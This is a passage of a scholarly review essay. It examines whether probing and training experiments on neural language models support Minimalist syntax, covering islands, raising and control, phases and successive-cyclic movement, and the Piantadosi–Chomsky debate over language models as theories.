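Almost all of this evidence bears much more on whether children need inborn constraints than on Minimalism. As Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) point out in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus isn't specific to Minimalism or any other theory. Howitt and colleagues cite work in Lexical-Functional Grammar and Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, alongside Chomsky's, for the idea that constructions with gaps share one representation. A network that learns islands is learning facts that all these theories try to describe.

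Linguists also disagree about whether islands belong to grammar. Some attribute them to the difficulty of processing such sentences, others to the way speakers present information. Wilcox and colleagues observe that either kind of account is compatible with the relevant limits being inborn or learned. The graded ratings for joined verb phrases are awkward only for a theory that bans such gaps outright. They don't rule out a grammatical account, since Graf's tiers, described earlier, can produce intermediate judgements using probabilities.

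Showing that a network can learn English islands answers only part of the question of whether islands are innate. Similar islands occur in unrelated languages, and Wilcox and his co-authors expect the strongest arguments on either side to come from comparing languages. If a network would learn an English without islands just as easily, its success with ordinary English does not explain why islands recur. One could test this with the method of altered languages, by rewriting English so that question words move freely out of relative clauses and training a second network on the result. The studies of islands above cannot answer this question because they used ordinary English, sometimes with grammatical sentences added or removed.

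Exact theories do differ on a few of the constructions. The shortest move constraint in Stabler's Minimalist Grammars applies when two question words compete to move, as in "What do you wonder how to solve?", but the test sentences for embedded questions used "whether". If "whether" starts at the front of its clause and never moves, the constraint does not apply. In that case, the networks' success on those sentences is not evidence about the constraint, and testing sentences with "how" would be more informative.

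Parasitic gaps are a problem for the basic formalism. The word "who" has one category feature, d, so only one word can select it, yet in "who John's talking to is going to annoy", both "to" and "annoy" need a noun phrase. A silent noun phrase could fill the second place, but unless something restricts it, the grammar also allows "I know that the lion devoured yesterday", where "devoured" has no overt object. A Minimalist has to add a device before the theory predicts anything about the sentences the networks got wrong.

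Combinatory categorial grammar needs no extra rule for across-the-board movement. "John met" and "Bill hugged" both lack an object on the right, so they have the same category, and "and" can join them to give "who John met and Bill hugged". "Bill hugged Carol" lacks nothing, so "and" cannot join it to "John met". The island and its exception therefore follow from one rule. Steedman had to add a rule for parasitic gaps. A learner with a bias towards such grammars might therefore find across-the-board movement easier than parasitic gaps, which fits every score in the retraining table. This is weak support, because across-the-board sentences may simply be more common in the training text, and nobody has shown that a Transformer has that bias.

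Minimalism makes a more distinctive claim, that a moved phrase stops at the edge of each phase it passes through. Testing this requires evidence about structure inside the network.

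## Do networks represent structure that only Minimalism posits?

Minimalist trees contain many things that nobody pronounces, such as silent subjects, copies of moved phrases and phase boundaries. Researchers test whether a network represents anything like them by examining its internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each word at each layer.

### Measuring distances in a tree

A structural probe is a linear map, trained on these internal states, that predicts distances between words in a syntactic tree. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced it in 2019. They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on and have no phrases or silent elements. In "Alice scolds Bill", both names depend on "scolds", so each is one link from the verb and two links from the other.

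If $h_u$ is the internal state for word $u$ and $B$ is a matrix, the probe's distance between two words is

$$d_B(u, v) = \lVert B\,(h_u - h_v) \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$ until these distances come close to the number of links between words in a large set of annotated sentences. Suppose $B$ turns the difference between "Alice" and "scolds" into (1, 0), and the difference between "scolds" and "Bill" into (0, 1). Squaring the entries and adding them gives a distance of 1 for each pair. The difference between "Alice" and "Bill" is then (1, 1), which gives a distance of 2, as in the tree.

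A probe trained on dependency trees can still be used to test Minimalism, even though those trees have no phases or silent subjects. Experimenters can choose sentences that have the same dependency tree but different Minimalist trees. If the probe predicts different distances between their words, the difference can't come from the trees it was trained on.

### Raising and control

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to pairs like "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". On the usual Minimalist analysis, the first sentence involves raising, in which "they" starts out as the subject of "annoy" and moves up. The second involves control, in which "wanted" gives "they" a role of its own and the lower clause has a separate silent subject. The two verbs also differ in whether they allow "there" as a subject. "There seemed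 to be a mouse stuck in the house" is fine, but "There wanted to be a mouse stuck in the house" is not.

Many Minimalists also assume that "want" takes a full clause, while "seem" takes one without the top layer. If so, the words of the main clause should be further from the words of the lower clause after "want" than after "seem".

Kennedy generated 33,120 sentences from six verbs of each kind and tested eight networks from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights.

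| Pair of words | After "wanted" | After "seemed" | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "they" and "annoy" | 2.04 | 1.82 | 0.00003 |
| "they" and "to" | 2.86 | 2.74 | 0.035 |
| "they" and "him" | 2.98 | 2.76 | below 0.00001 |
| "annoy" and "him" (control) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

The first three distances are 4 to 12 per cent longer after "wanted", and the last, which lies wholly inside the lower clause, doesn't change. But "to" is also inside the lower clause, so a larger clause should lengthen the distance to it as much as the distance to "annoy". Analysed individually, only two of the eight networks showed a significant difference for "to". Kennedy calls this puzzling and suggests that words with so little meaning may carry structure differently. She also accepts that the distances might be longer because "wanted" gives its subject an extra role, rather than because the tree is bigger.

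Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar distinguishes raising from control without the bigger tree. Abeillé (2024) explains in *Control and raising* that both verbs take the same kind of verb phrase in this theory. "Seem" shares its entire subject with the lower verb and gives that subject no role, while "want" gives its subject a role, and the two verbs' subjects merely refer to the same person. If a network's distances reflect such sharing, "they" should be closer to "annoy" after "seemed" than after "wanted", but there is no reason for "to" to be further away after "wanted". Kennedy's results are good evidence that these networks distinguish raising from control, but they don't favour the Minimalist account, and the weak result for "to" fits Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar slightly better.

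### One, two and three phases

Phases should be a better test, because no rival theory has them under that name. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) compared three kinds of question, extending Kennedy's earlier work on smaller networks.

| Question | Phases that "what" has to leave |
|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | One: the main verb phrase |
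| What did she expect him to eat? | Two: the lower verb phrase and the main one |
| What did she think he ate? | Three: the lower verb phrase, the lower clause and the main verb phrase |

These counts assume that "him eat" is too small to contain a phase of its own, which Chen and Chin acknowledge is disputed.

They built 1,000 such triples and tested 13 models with 1 to 27 billion weights, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained a probe for every layer of every model on English web text annotated in Universal Dependencies, a standard scheme for dependency trees. Then they measured the distances from "what" to the pronoun and from the pronoun to the lower verb.

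| Change from "see him eat" | "expect him to eat" | "think he ate" |
|---|---|---|
| "What" to pronoun | Mostly longer in 10 of 13 models | Longer in all 13, by 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Pronoun to lower verb | Longer in all 13, by 0.08 to 0.31 | Shorter in all 13, by 0.10 to 0.29 |

The figures are medians over the layers where a model showed a significant change. The distances for "see him eat" were around 2 to 3, so the changes in the second row are roughly 3 to 15 per cent of those distances.

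Chen and Chin base their argument on the second row. They say the pronoun and the lower verb are one link apart in all three dependency trees, so the probe's training gives no reason for the distance to change. The word "to" could explain why the distance grows in the infinitive, but it can't explain a difference between "him eat" and "he ate", because the pronoun and verb are adjacent in both. The idea that more structure always means more distance can't explain why any distance would shrink.

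They also replaced internal states, as Kallini and her co-authors did to trace a subject's number. They recorded a model's state at "think" in one question, substituted it for the state at "expect" in the matching question, and measured the same two distances in the later layers.

The words of the second question stay the same, so "to" and the form of the pronoun can't explain a change. The distance from "what" to the pronoun should grow, and the distance from the pronoun to the lower verb should shrink. Replacing "think" with "expect" should have the opposite effect. In 8 of the 13 models, all four changes were in the predicted direction, typically by 0.2 to 0.6. Replacing a verb with another of the same kind never changed a distance by more than 0.17.

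Eight of the 13 models passed, more than the roughly three that would pass if each distance moved at random and the second replacement always mirrored the first. In two of the other five, the distance from "what" moved the wrong way in both replacements. In the remaining three, the distance between pronoun and verb moved the wrong way when "think" replaced "expect". Chen and Chin have no general explanation for these exceptions.

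### Does the result need phases?

Phase theory is about syntactic operations, so it implies nothing about distances between the vectors a network uses to represent words without a further assumption. Chen and Chin add one they call "phase-internal cohesion", which is that two words in the same phase should be closer together in the network than two words separated by a phase boundary.

In "expect him to eat", the edge of the lower verb phrase separates the pronoun from the verb, which increases the distance between them. The same edge separates them in "think he ate", but there the lower clause is a phase containing both words, which should bring them closer. The theory doesn't determine which effect is stronger. It predicts that the words are closer in "he ate" than in "him to eat", but not that they are closer than in "him eat". So phase theory, even with cohesion added, did not predict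 the shrinkage, which is the most striking part of the result. Chen and Chin call cohesion one possible account.

#### Another theory with the same unit

Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar also treats the finite clause as a unit, but without positing phases. Abeillé shows this by moving a long noun phrase to the end of the sentence. "We expected to understand all those who attended the class" is possible when the people who attended are the ones who understand, but "We expected that understand all those who attended the class" is not. She concludes that "expect" takes two complements with an infinitive, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, as "let" and "see" do, but only one with a finite verb, the whole clause.

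On this analysis "him" belongs to the main clause and "he" to the lower one. That would explain why "he" is closer than "him" to the lower verb and further from "what" at the front of the main clause. The same analysis explains the replacement experiment. A state taken from "think" leads the network to treat the next noun phrase as part of a new clause, which brings the pronoun closer to the lower verb and takes it further from "what". Chen and Chin are right that only structure specific to each pair of words could produce opposite changes, but an ordinary clause boundary is structure of that kind.

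Their analysis puts the pronoun in the main clause for three of their four infinitive verbs ("want", "allow" and "need"), and they give the cohesion account only for "expect". Yet the distance between the pronoun and the lower verb grew in all 13 models for both groups, so the cause may be something the groups share, such as the word "to" or a pronoun that behaves like an object.

#### What the probes learned

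The claim that the dependency distances are constant also seems to be wrong. In a finite clause, the subject depends directly on its verb, so they are one link apart. Universal Dependencies' *xcomp*, the guideline for clauses that lack a subject of their own, includes the example "We expect them to change their minds". Both "them" and "change" depend on "expect", "them" as its object, so they are two links apart. Universal Dependencies' *Specific constructions* treats "let you get a pet" the same way, as does an entry in Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* for "it" before a bare "go".

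| Question | Pronoun to lower verb, in links | "What" to pronoun, in links |
|---|---|---|
| see him eat | 2 (Chen and Chin: 1) | 3 (Chen and Chin: 2) |
| expect him to eat | 2 (1) | 3 (2) |
| think he ate | 1 (1) | 2 (2) |

Chen and Chin checked their sentences with an automatic parser that follows a different scheme, and said that the two schemes agree on the relevant links. Under the guidelines, a probe that had learned its task would give a shorter distance for "he ate" than for "him eat". The shorter distance would then result from the probe's training, and the extra word "to" could explain the longer distance in the infinitive.

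The annotation can't explain all the results. It predicts a drop of a whole link, but the observed drops were at most 0.29. It also predicts that "what" is closer to "he" than to "him", but in all 13 models "what" was further from "he". This second result is the better evidence that the networks represent clause boundaries, because it goes against what the probes learned. Chen and Chin could test the annotation's effect directly by changing it so that "him" depends on "eat", retraining the probes and checking whether the shrinkage remains.

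Chen and Chin ran one further control, with "expect" as the main verb in both "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" The distance between the pronoun and the lower verb was longer in the infinitive in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. But the distance in the finite clause was now slightly longer than in "see him eat" in 4 of the 13 models, so the change of direction disappeared. They say that "expect" is less typical with a finite clause. The difference between the infinitive and the finite clause remains in every model, but the word "to" could also produce it.

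#### Other versions of phases

Minimalists disagree about which units are phases. Huang (2022) describes Chomsky's 2000 definition, which is based on whether a unit expresses a proposition, and later work on finite clauses that don't behave like phases. Combining cohesion with different published definitions of a phase gives different predictions.

Bošković (2019), in *Now I'm a phase, now I'm not a phase*, argues that the highest phrase built around any noun, verb, adjective or preposition is a phase. On that view, the highest phrase around "eat" should be a phase in all three questions. Keine (2020), in *Locality Domains in Syntax*, uses evidence from reading to argue that clauses are phases and verb phrases are not. Keine and Zeijlstra (2025), in *Clause-internal successive cyclicity*, question whether stops in the middle of a clause are evidence of a phase there. *The Comp Trace Effect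 and Contextuality of the EPP* (2021) lists analyses, including one by Chomsky from 2015, in which some embedded clauses are smaller than others. If "he ate" is one of the smaller ones, it may contain no clause phase.

| Version of phases | Units with both pronoun and verb inside one lower phase | Prediction for their distance, given cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Chin's | "he ate" | Shorter in the finite clause than in the infinitive |
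| Bošković's, with the pronoun inside the lower phrase | All three | No difference |
| Keine's, with only clauses as phases | "he ate" | Shorter in the finite clause; the other two equal |
| Smaller finite clause | None | Finite clause and infinitive equal, both longer than "him eat" |

Two of the four versions don't predict the observed difference between the finite clause and the infinitive. A Minimalist who held one of them would more likely give up cohesion than change the theory of phases.

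### Does a moved phrase stop on the way?

Linguists call the stops that a moved phrase makes at the edges of phases successive-cyclic movement. Psychologists have looked for such stops by timing readers. In an experiment with 98 people, Edward Gibson and Tessa Warren compared sentences like these:

- The manager who the consultant claimed that the proposal had pleased will hire Alice.
- The manager who the consultant's claim about the proposal had pleased will hire Alice.

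People read "pleased" faster in the first sentence, where "who" crosses the edge of a clause, just before "that", and can stop there. In the second sentence, "who" crosses only a noun phrase, which has no stopping place. Gibson and Warren propose that the stop refreshes the reader's memory of "who" and shortens the distance to "pleased". Keine found signs of stops at the edges of clauses but no comparable signs at the edges of verb phrases, so the human evidence supports only some of the stops in the usual theory.

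In *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models*, Koo and Kim (2026) gave 24 sets of such sentences to GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo and OPT, and measured the surprisal of "pleased". Surprisal did not differ significantly between the clause and the noun phrase in any of the three models. For GPT-Neo the difference was 0.08 bits (95 per cent confidence interval about −1.2 to 1.1).

A second experiment used sentences in which the question word stands alone, such as "I do not know which manager, but Alice claimed that the proposal had pleased one of the managers". An earlier study of 120 readers had found the same advantage for clauses in such sentences. Only GPT-2 XL showed a difference, and it was in the opposite direction, with "pleased" 1.40 bits more surprising in the version with a clause (p = 0.049). This could easily be chance, because the p-value is so close to the usual threshold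 and there were six comparisons between clause and noun phrase.

Koo and Kim conclude that the models lack knowledge of the intermediate stops, and that this supports the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The experiment is too weak to support these conclusions. An uncertainty of more than one bit in either direction leaves room for a sizeable effect, and Koo and Kim say their models were relatively small and larger ones might differ. In addition, surprisal measures how predictable "pleased" is, while Gibson and Warren explain the human effect by the effort of recalling "who". A Transformer can look back at "who" directly, however far away it is, so it could represent every stop without predicting "pleased" any better.

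If a larger network did show the effect, Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar could explain it too. In that theory, every phrase between the question word and its gap, including the embedded clause, carries a record that something is missing. Evidence that a network keeps track of "who" at the edge of a clause would therefore fit both this theory and Minimalism. The evidence would favour Minimalism only if the record appeared at the edges of phases and not at the phrases in between.

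### Probes and behaviour

A probe can find structure in a network that doesn't affect what the network predicts. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each of 32 models with up to 8 billion weights. They measured how accurately each probe recovered the dependency trees of the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, and compared this with how often each model chose the grammatical sentence in the minimal pairs.

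Across all of BLiMP, none of the probes predicted the models' scores. Differences in the structural probe's accuracy accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores (p = 0.12), and differences in the accuracy of a probe that picks the word each word depends on accounted for none of it (p = 0.998). Probe accuracy was also unrelated to scores on subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies, where one would most expect syntactic structure to matter.

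Only sentences with words like "herself" showed a significant correlation between the probe's performance and the test scores. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because a control probe, trained to recover similarities between words that have nothing to do with syntax, closely tracked scores on pairs that test irregular verb forms. With so many comparisons, a probe and a test can match for reasons unrelated to structure.

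They also looked at single links. To choose between "Alice scolds Bill" and "Alice scold Bill", a network should need the link between "Alice" and the verb. For the harder tests of agreement and filler-gap dependencies, they checked whether the probe found the crucial link in sentences where the model chose correctly and missed it where the model chose wrongly. The probe's success matched the model's in 40 to 60 per cent of cases, about the rate expected by chance.

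This doesn't prove that networks ignore syntactic structure, since a network could use it in a form that a linear probe misses. The comparison was also between models, while Chen and Chin compared sentences within each model. Their replacement experiment showed that the state at the main verb affects later states, but they don't show whether the models' behaviour depends on the structure they measured. They could find out by making the same replacement and recording the probabilities of the next words, provided they first chose a prediction that differs between phases and ordinary clauses.

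## What does a network's success or failure prove about a theory?

A network either learns a language or fails to, and the language is either possible or impossible for people. Each of the four combinations bears on three separate claims: that children have an inborn grammar, that the network resembles a human learner, and that a particular theory such as Minimalism is right.

| Result | Inborn grammar in children | Network as a model of people | Minimalism |
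|---|---|---|---|
| It learns a possible language | Less need for one, if the network had only a child's share of words | Meets a minimum requirement | No effect, because rival theories describe the same language |
| It fails to learn a possible language | Slight support, since a better learner might succeed | Counts against this network | No effect, for the same reason |
| It easily learns an impossible language | Slight support, since this learner lacks the limits that children have | Counts against this network | An effect only if rival theories allow the language |
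| It finds an impossible language hard | Less need for one, if the network had no inborn grammar itself | Counts in its favour, unless any learner would find the language hard | An effect only if rival theories allow the language and the network resembles people |

The last column is nearly empty because a result favours one theory over another only if it was likelier on one than on the other. For two theories A and B,

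$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{result})}{P(B \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)}$$

Minimalism and Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar both describe English islands. A network is equally likely to learn islands whichever theory is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a network's success doesn't change the odds between the two theories.

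The table also explains a disagreement about which results matter more. The computational linguists Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman consider a network's successes more informative than its failures, while Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, consider failures more informative, because the two groups have different questions in mind. One success is enough to show that a text contains the evidence needed to learn a rule. It is weak evidence that people learn the rule in the same way, just as a digital clock and a mechanical one can show the same time. A failure rules out that network, with that training text, as a model of people, though a related network might do better.

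All of this assumes somebody knows which languages are impossible. Leivada and colleagues think linguists don't know this well enough yet, and call strong claims in either direction premature.

### From a probability to a conclusion

Getting from a measured probability to any cell of the table takes several linking hypotheses.

Judging a theory by a network's performance assumes that the network's probabilities reflect what it has learned about grammar. Kodner and his co-authors found that in two thirds of the sentences that test subject-verb agreement in BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs, the subject stands right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between them, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", but the verb still agrees with the first noun. A network that had learned only "agree with the first noun" would get a perfect score on these sentences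 without any knowledge of phrases.

Generative linguists ask speakers whether a sentence is well formed, but even a well-designed set of sentence pairs only tests whether a network ranks one sentence above another. Hao points out that this affects the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Children rarely hear that a sentence is wrong, so it is a puzzle how they abandon a wrong rule once they have adopted it. A network only has to assign the rule's results a lower probability than the sentences common in its training text, so it never has to abandon the rule.

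The probability of a string is also weak evidence of its structure. In *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, Portelance and Jasbi (2024) use the phrase "pancakes or bacon and eggs", which can mean either a choice between pancakes and a plate of bacon and eggs, or eggs with either pancakes or bacon. Suppose one grammar gives the structures for these two readings probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002, and another gives them 0.0001 and 0.0007. Both give the string a total probability of 0.0008, so its surprisal is the same under both grammars. Portelance and Jasbi think that networks do contain information about how a string is derived, but that researchers don't always know how to extract it.

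Another linking hypothesis is that whatever is easy for a network to learn is easy for a child. Kallini and Potts accept that a network is only as useful as the hypotheses that connect it to people. The evidence that networks and children find the same things easy is mixed. Children learning English often say "feeled" for "felt", making such errors in 5 to 10 per cent of the relevant forms. They rarely make the opposite error, such as "wang" for "winged" (about 0.2 per cent). According to Kodner and his co-authors, four decades of neural networks had failed to reproduce this asymmetry, even when the networks got most verbs right.

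The argument that children need no inborn grammar also requires the network to be a neutral learner. In one experiment that Kodner and his co-authors cite, several kinds of network were trained on a few examples that fit both a structural rule and a linear one. Transformers learned the structural rule, while convolutional networks, which process a small window of the input at a time, learned the linear one. The training task matters too. Futrell and Mahowald describe recurrent networks that learned a linear rule when trained to turn statements into questions. They also describe later work in which a different training objective on the same data led to the structural rule. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive* adds that a network can have biases researchers don't know about. So a network's success shows what one design can do with one training task.

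### Is a language model a theory of language?

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, holds that it is. He imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance, r, or with its square. The physicist can write one formula that covers both possibilities:

$$F(r, \alpha) = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \frac{1}{r^2}$$

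The measurements then determine α. A value near 0 means that the square is right, so choosing the number also chooses the theory. Piantadosi argues that training a network does the same with billions of numbers and a much larger space of theories.

Neural language models write grammatical text, although nobody built binary branching, island constraints or any other principle of Chomsky's into them. They are also exact enough to run, which Piantadosi says is untrue of most generative linguistics. Chomsky objects that a system able to learn anything explains nothing, and compares it to a theory of physics consisting of "Anything goes". Piantadosi answers that no such system exists, because every network design has biases and so amounts to a hypothesis. For example, a simple three-layer network can in principle compute whatever a Transformer can, but it predicts text badly. He adds that Chomsky's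 explanation of why languages are as they are stops at Merge, and that nobody has shown Merge to be simpler than other operations that could serve the same purpose.

Kodner and his co-authors reply that the physicist already had two hypotheses and fitted α only to choose between them. Neural networks can predict the paths of three bodies moving under gravity, for which no general formula exists, but nobody wants to replace physics with those networks. Experimenters also use linguistic theory to decide what to test. The test collections include the contrast between "I think she loves herself" and "I think she loves myself" because Chomsky proposed a principle about what words like "herself" and "myself" can refer to.

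Ramchand adds that nobody can look inside a trained network and read off the equation. A large enough network can approximate any computable function, and it represents them all in much the same way. Chesi replies that this argument is risky, because unrestricted phrase-structure rules can also carry out any computation, and by the same logic linguists would have to reject Chomsky's early grammars. He thinks the theory is the network's design, which corresponds to a child's inborn ability to learn, and that critics are wrongly looking at the trained network, which corresponds to an adult's grammar. Portelance and Jasbi make the same distinction, and suggest comparing a design that starts with categories such as noun and verb with one that has to discover its own. The two designs would be rival hypotheses about Universal Grammar.

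This is the most defensible sense in which a language model is a theory, but it weakens Piantadosi's conclusion. A Transformer is an exact hypothesis about a learner, but it is false as a hypothesis about children because it needs far more text than they hear. Its success can still show that some learner can acquire grammar without inborn principles, but not that children could do so from what they hear.

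Piantadosi concedes that the networks' training text is at least a few thousand times larger than a child's. He predicts that small changes in design will close the gap. So far they haven't, at least for yes-or-no questions.

He also relies on Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi's proof that an ideal learner can work out any computable language from examples of its sentences alone. Kodner and his co-authors point out that this learner has to make calculations that no program can carry out, and that the result holds only if a computable process generated the examples. They know of no method that learns every computable language with a feasible amount of time and data. A child must therefore have some limits on what it considers, though the mathematics doesn't require the limits to be specific to language.

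### Are language models useless in principle?

Bolhuis and colleagues say that language models are useless for linguistics because the models are probabilistic and work on strings of words. In their view, human language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures, which may never become strings. Bolhuis and colleagues also contrast the 20 watts the brain uses with the 70 megawatts that one company's data centre reportedly needs.

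Their case depends most on impossible languages. Milway's *A Response to Piantadosi (2023)* quotes the clearest version of the argument, which Chomsky gave in a public discussion in 2022. He said that a system can be too weak or too strong. More data may repair a weak system, but a system that learns impossible languages as well as possible ones can't be repaired. He compared it to a periodic table that listed all the possible elements and all the impossible ones without distinguishing them. Milway adds that Chomsky has never denied that a statistical model with enough data could predict better than any scientific theory, so fluent chatbots don't contradict him.

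Futrell and Mahowald use the name "String Statistics Strawman" for the argument that a network trained on strings can learn only string statistics. Children also receive only a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sound. Probabilities are compatible with hierarchy, since one can attach them to a Minimalist Grammar. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that the electricity to train the kind of small model linguists use costs about 36 cents.

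Futrell and Mahowald also answer the objection that networks may produce language by quite different means from people. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echo, but Futrell and Mahowald say that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot about what catching prey requires if they could examine the brains of sharks. This is a good answer to the claim that studying networks is useless in principle. However, it does not justify inferring a dolphin's mechanism from a shark's, and many of the experiments on networks attempt that kind of inference.

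### Soft biases and hard limits

In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Futrell and Mahowald reject both the view that networks show nothing about language and the view that networks have made theories of linguistic structure worthless. In a reply to critics a year later, they don't deny that children have innate biases, but argue that these can be soft, meaning that the learner prefers some grammars without excluding others, and that many may serve other kinds of learning as well as language.

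Rawski and Heinz object that every learner has hard limits, since none can consider a rule that no program could compute. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but find it trivial, because what a large network learns depends mostly on its bias toward some rules over others within those limits.

Whether soft biases are enough for a child depends on how much evidence the child gets. Suppose a learner initially considers a wrong rule 1,000 times more likely than the right one, and each relevant sentence doubles the odds of the right one. Ten such sentences would overturn the preference, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If they occur once in every 100 million words, GPT-3's training text contained more than a thousand of them, but a child who hears 11 million words a year would take about 90 years to hear ten. A learner with a hard limit that excluded the wrong rule would need none. The success of networks trained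 on billions of words therefore shows that soft biases can be enough, but not that they are enough for a child.

Futrell and Mahowald still think that the success of networks favours linguists who emphasise usage and statistics, because networks come from that tradition and a connectionist of the 1980s could say "I knew it could work". McCoy disagrees. He prepared networks with a generative theory of syllables, showing that a network can embody that kind of theory too. Existing language models may also have picked up a bias towards formal structure without anyone intending it, for instance from the computer code in their training text. If so, their success is partly a success for formal structure. The tradition a design comes from is poor evidence about how the trained network works, so McCoy seems to be right that the success of networks alone does not favour either school.

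### Can either side lose the argument?

Generative linguists seem to have an explanation for every result. If a network learns an impossible language, they can say that the network is unlike people. If it doesn't, they can say that the language was too complex or wasn't a language at all.

Probability theory limits how far anyone can go with this. Take the claim that networks are poor models of human learners, and suppose that someone gives it a probability of 80 per cent. Suppose also that a network would learn a particular impossible language with a probability of 75 per cent if the claim is true and 25 per cent if it is false. If the network learns the language, the probability of the claim rises to

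$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.75}{0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25} \approx 0.92$$

If the network fails, the same calculation gives 0.57. Anyone who counts success as evidence for the claim must count failure as evidence against it, unless the result was certain on any view. Bowers and Mitchell can claim that exception for random shuffles, but not for the version of English that moves every other word to the front.

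Some authors have said in advance what would count for or against them.

| Author | Commitment | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chomsky in 2022, quoted by Milway | Systems like GPT will learn impossible languages as well as real ones, and often better | Wrong for GPT-2 on most altered languages; nearly right for a model with 14 billion weights and a marker four words late |
| Ziv and colleagues | A network that separated possible from impossible languages would be evidence against the generative hypothesis | They found no separation; other groups found a partial one |
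| Piantadosi | Networks will learn from small amounts of data after small changes in design | Not yet for yes-or-no questions |
| Futrell and Mahowald | Networks that learned or benefited from formal machinery would be "a striking victory for generativism" | McCoy's syllable networks benefited; evidence from probes is in dispute |

The commitment by Ziv and his co-authors is the most useful, because it allows a result to count against the generative hypothesis itself. They reason that if a learner without an inborn grammar has the same limits as people, nobody needs an inborn grammar to explain those limits. By their standard, the partial separation that other groups found counts against the hypothesis, but the evidence is weak because many of the altered languages were poor examples of impossible ones.

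Bolhuis and his co-authors name no result that would change their minds. Kodner and his co-authors protect their position by defining Universal Grammar broadly. They write that if networks ever learn from as few words as a child hears, it will be because the networks have structural biases, and they ask what such biases are "if not some form of the Universal Grammar". On this definition, any successful learner confirms Universal Grammar, but the term no longer implies anything that Futrell and Mahowald deny.

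Defenders of neural networks can also explain away failures. Futrell and Mahowald warn against the "As Good As It Gets Assumption", the habit of treating the present limits of networks as permanent. They cite Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, who in 1988 spent much of a famous attack on neural networks criticising an odd way of coding sounds that later researchers dropped. But if every failure is temporary, no failure can count against networks as models of people. Someone with a commitment like Piantadosi's needs to name a date or an amount of data after which he would give it up.

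Minimalism makes no predictions about networks, so a network's results can hardly refute it, but its defenders cannot cite those results in its favour either. Ramchand blames her own field for this. She writes that without theories linking grammar to what people do when they learn, speak and understand, generative grammar predicts nothing about the data that psychologists and neuroscientists collect. She says the field has put much effort into arguing that it should not have to make such predictions. She also thinks it would threaten linguistics if reproducing patterns in data replaced understanding as the goal.

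### Is the dispute a social one?

Hao thinks that no argument can settle the matter, because the two sides agree on most of the substance and differ in their methods. For example, Chomsky's point in 1957 was that a learner needs some way of generalising beyond the sentences it has seen, and every language model has one. He wrote that any statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal as equally remote from English. Most language models give the first a higher probability, but he was criticising models that cannot generalise. Similarly, every learner depends on both data and built-in biases, so "nature or nurture" may be a false choice.

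According to Hao, the change has been in language models' social success. In 2019 OpenAI showed that its models could write text, but Piantadosi declared Chomsky's approach refuted only in 2023, after ChatGPT had become a commercial success. Generative linguistics itself grew with American military funding, much of it for machine translation, and the Ford Foundation once refused to fund the field because the field had cut itself off from the outside world. Hao advises generative linguists to give outsiders a stake in the field's success.

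Chesi accepts much of this, including the need for openness to other researchers. He agrees that the two sides often talk past each other, because Minimalists look for simplicity in the operations that build structure and network researchers look for it in the units and connections. He thinks their views cannot be compared yet, but could be once someone formulates explicit linking hypotheses.

One of Hao's examples supports Chesi. Generative linguists test whether a learner avoids the incorrect question "Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?" Hao argues that only a learner that forms questions by moving words would be prone to this mistake. On this view, a language model, which does not move words, should prefer the correct question by default, so its success would prove little. This is a linking hypothesis, and experiments have in effect tested it. Transformers trained on about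 as many words as a child hears chose the correct question only slightly more often than chance, so networks with that much training do not have this default preference.
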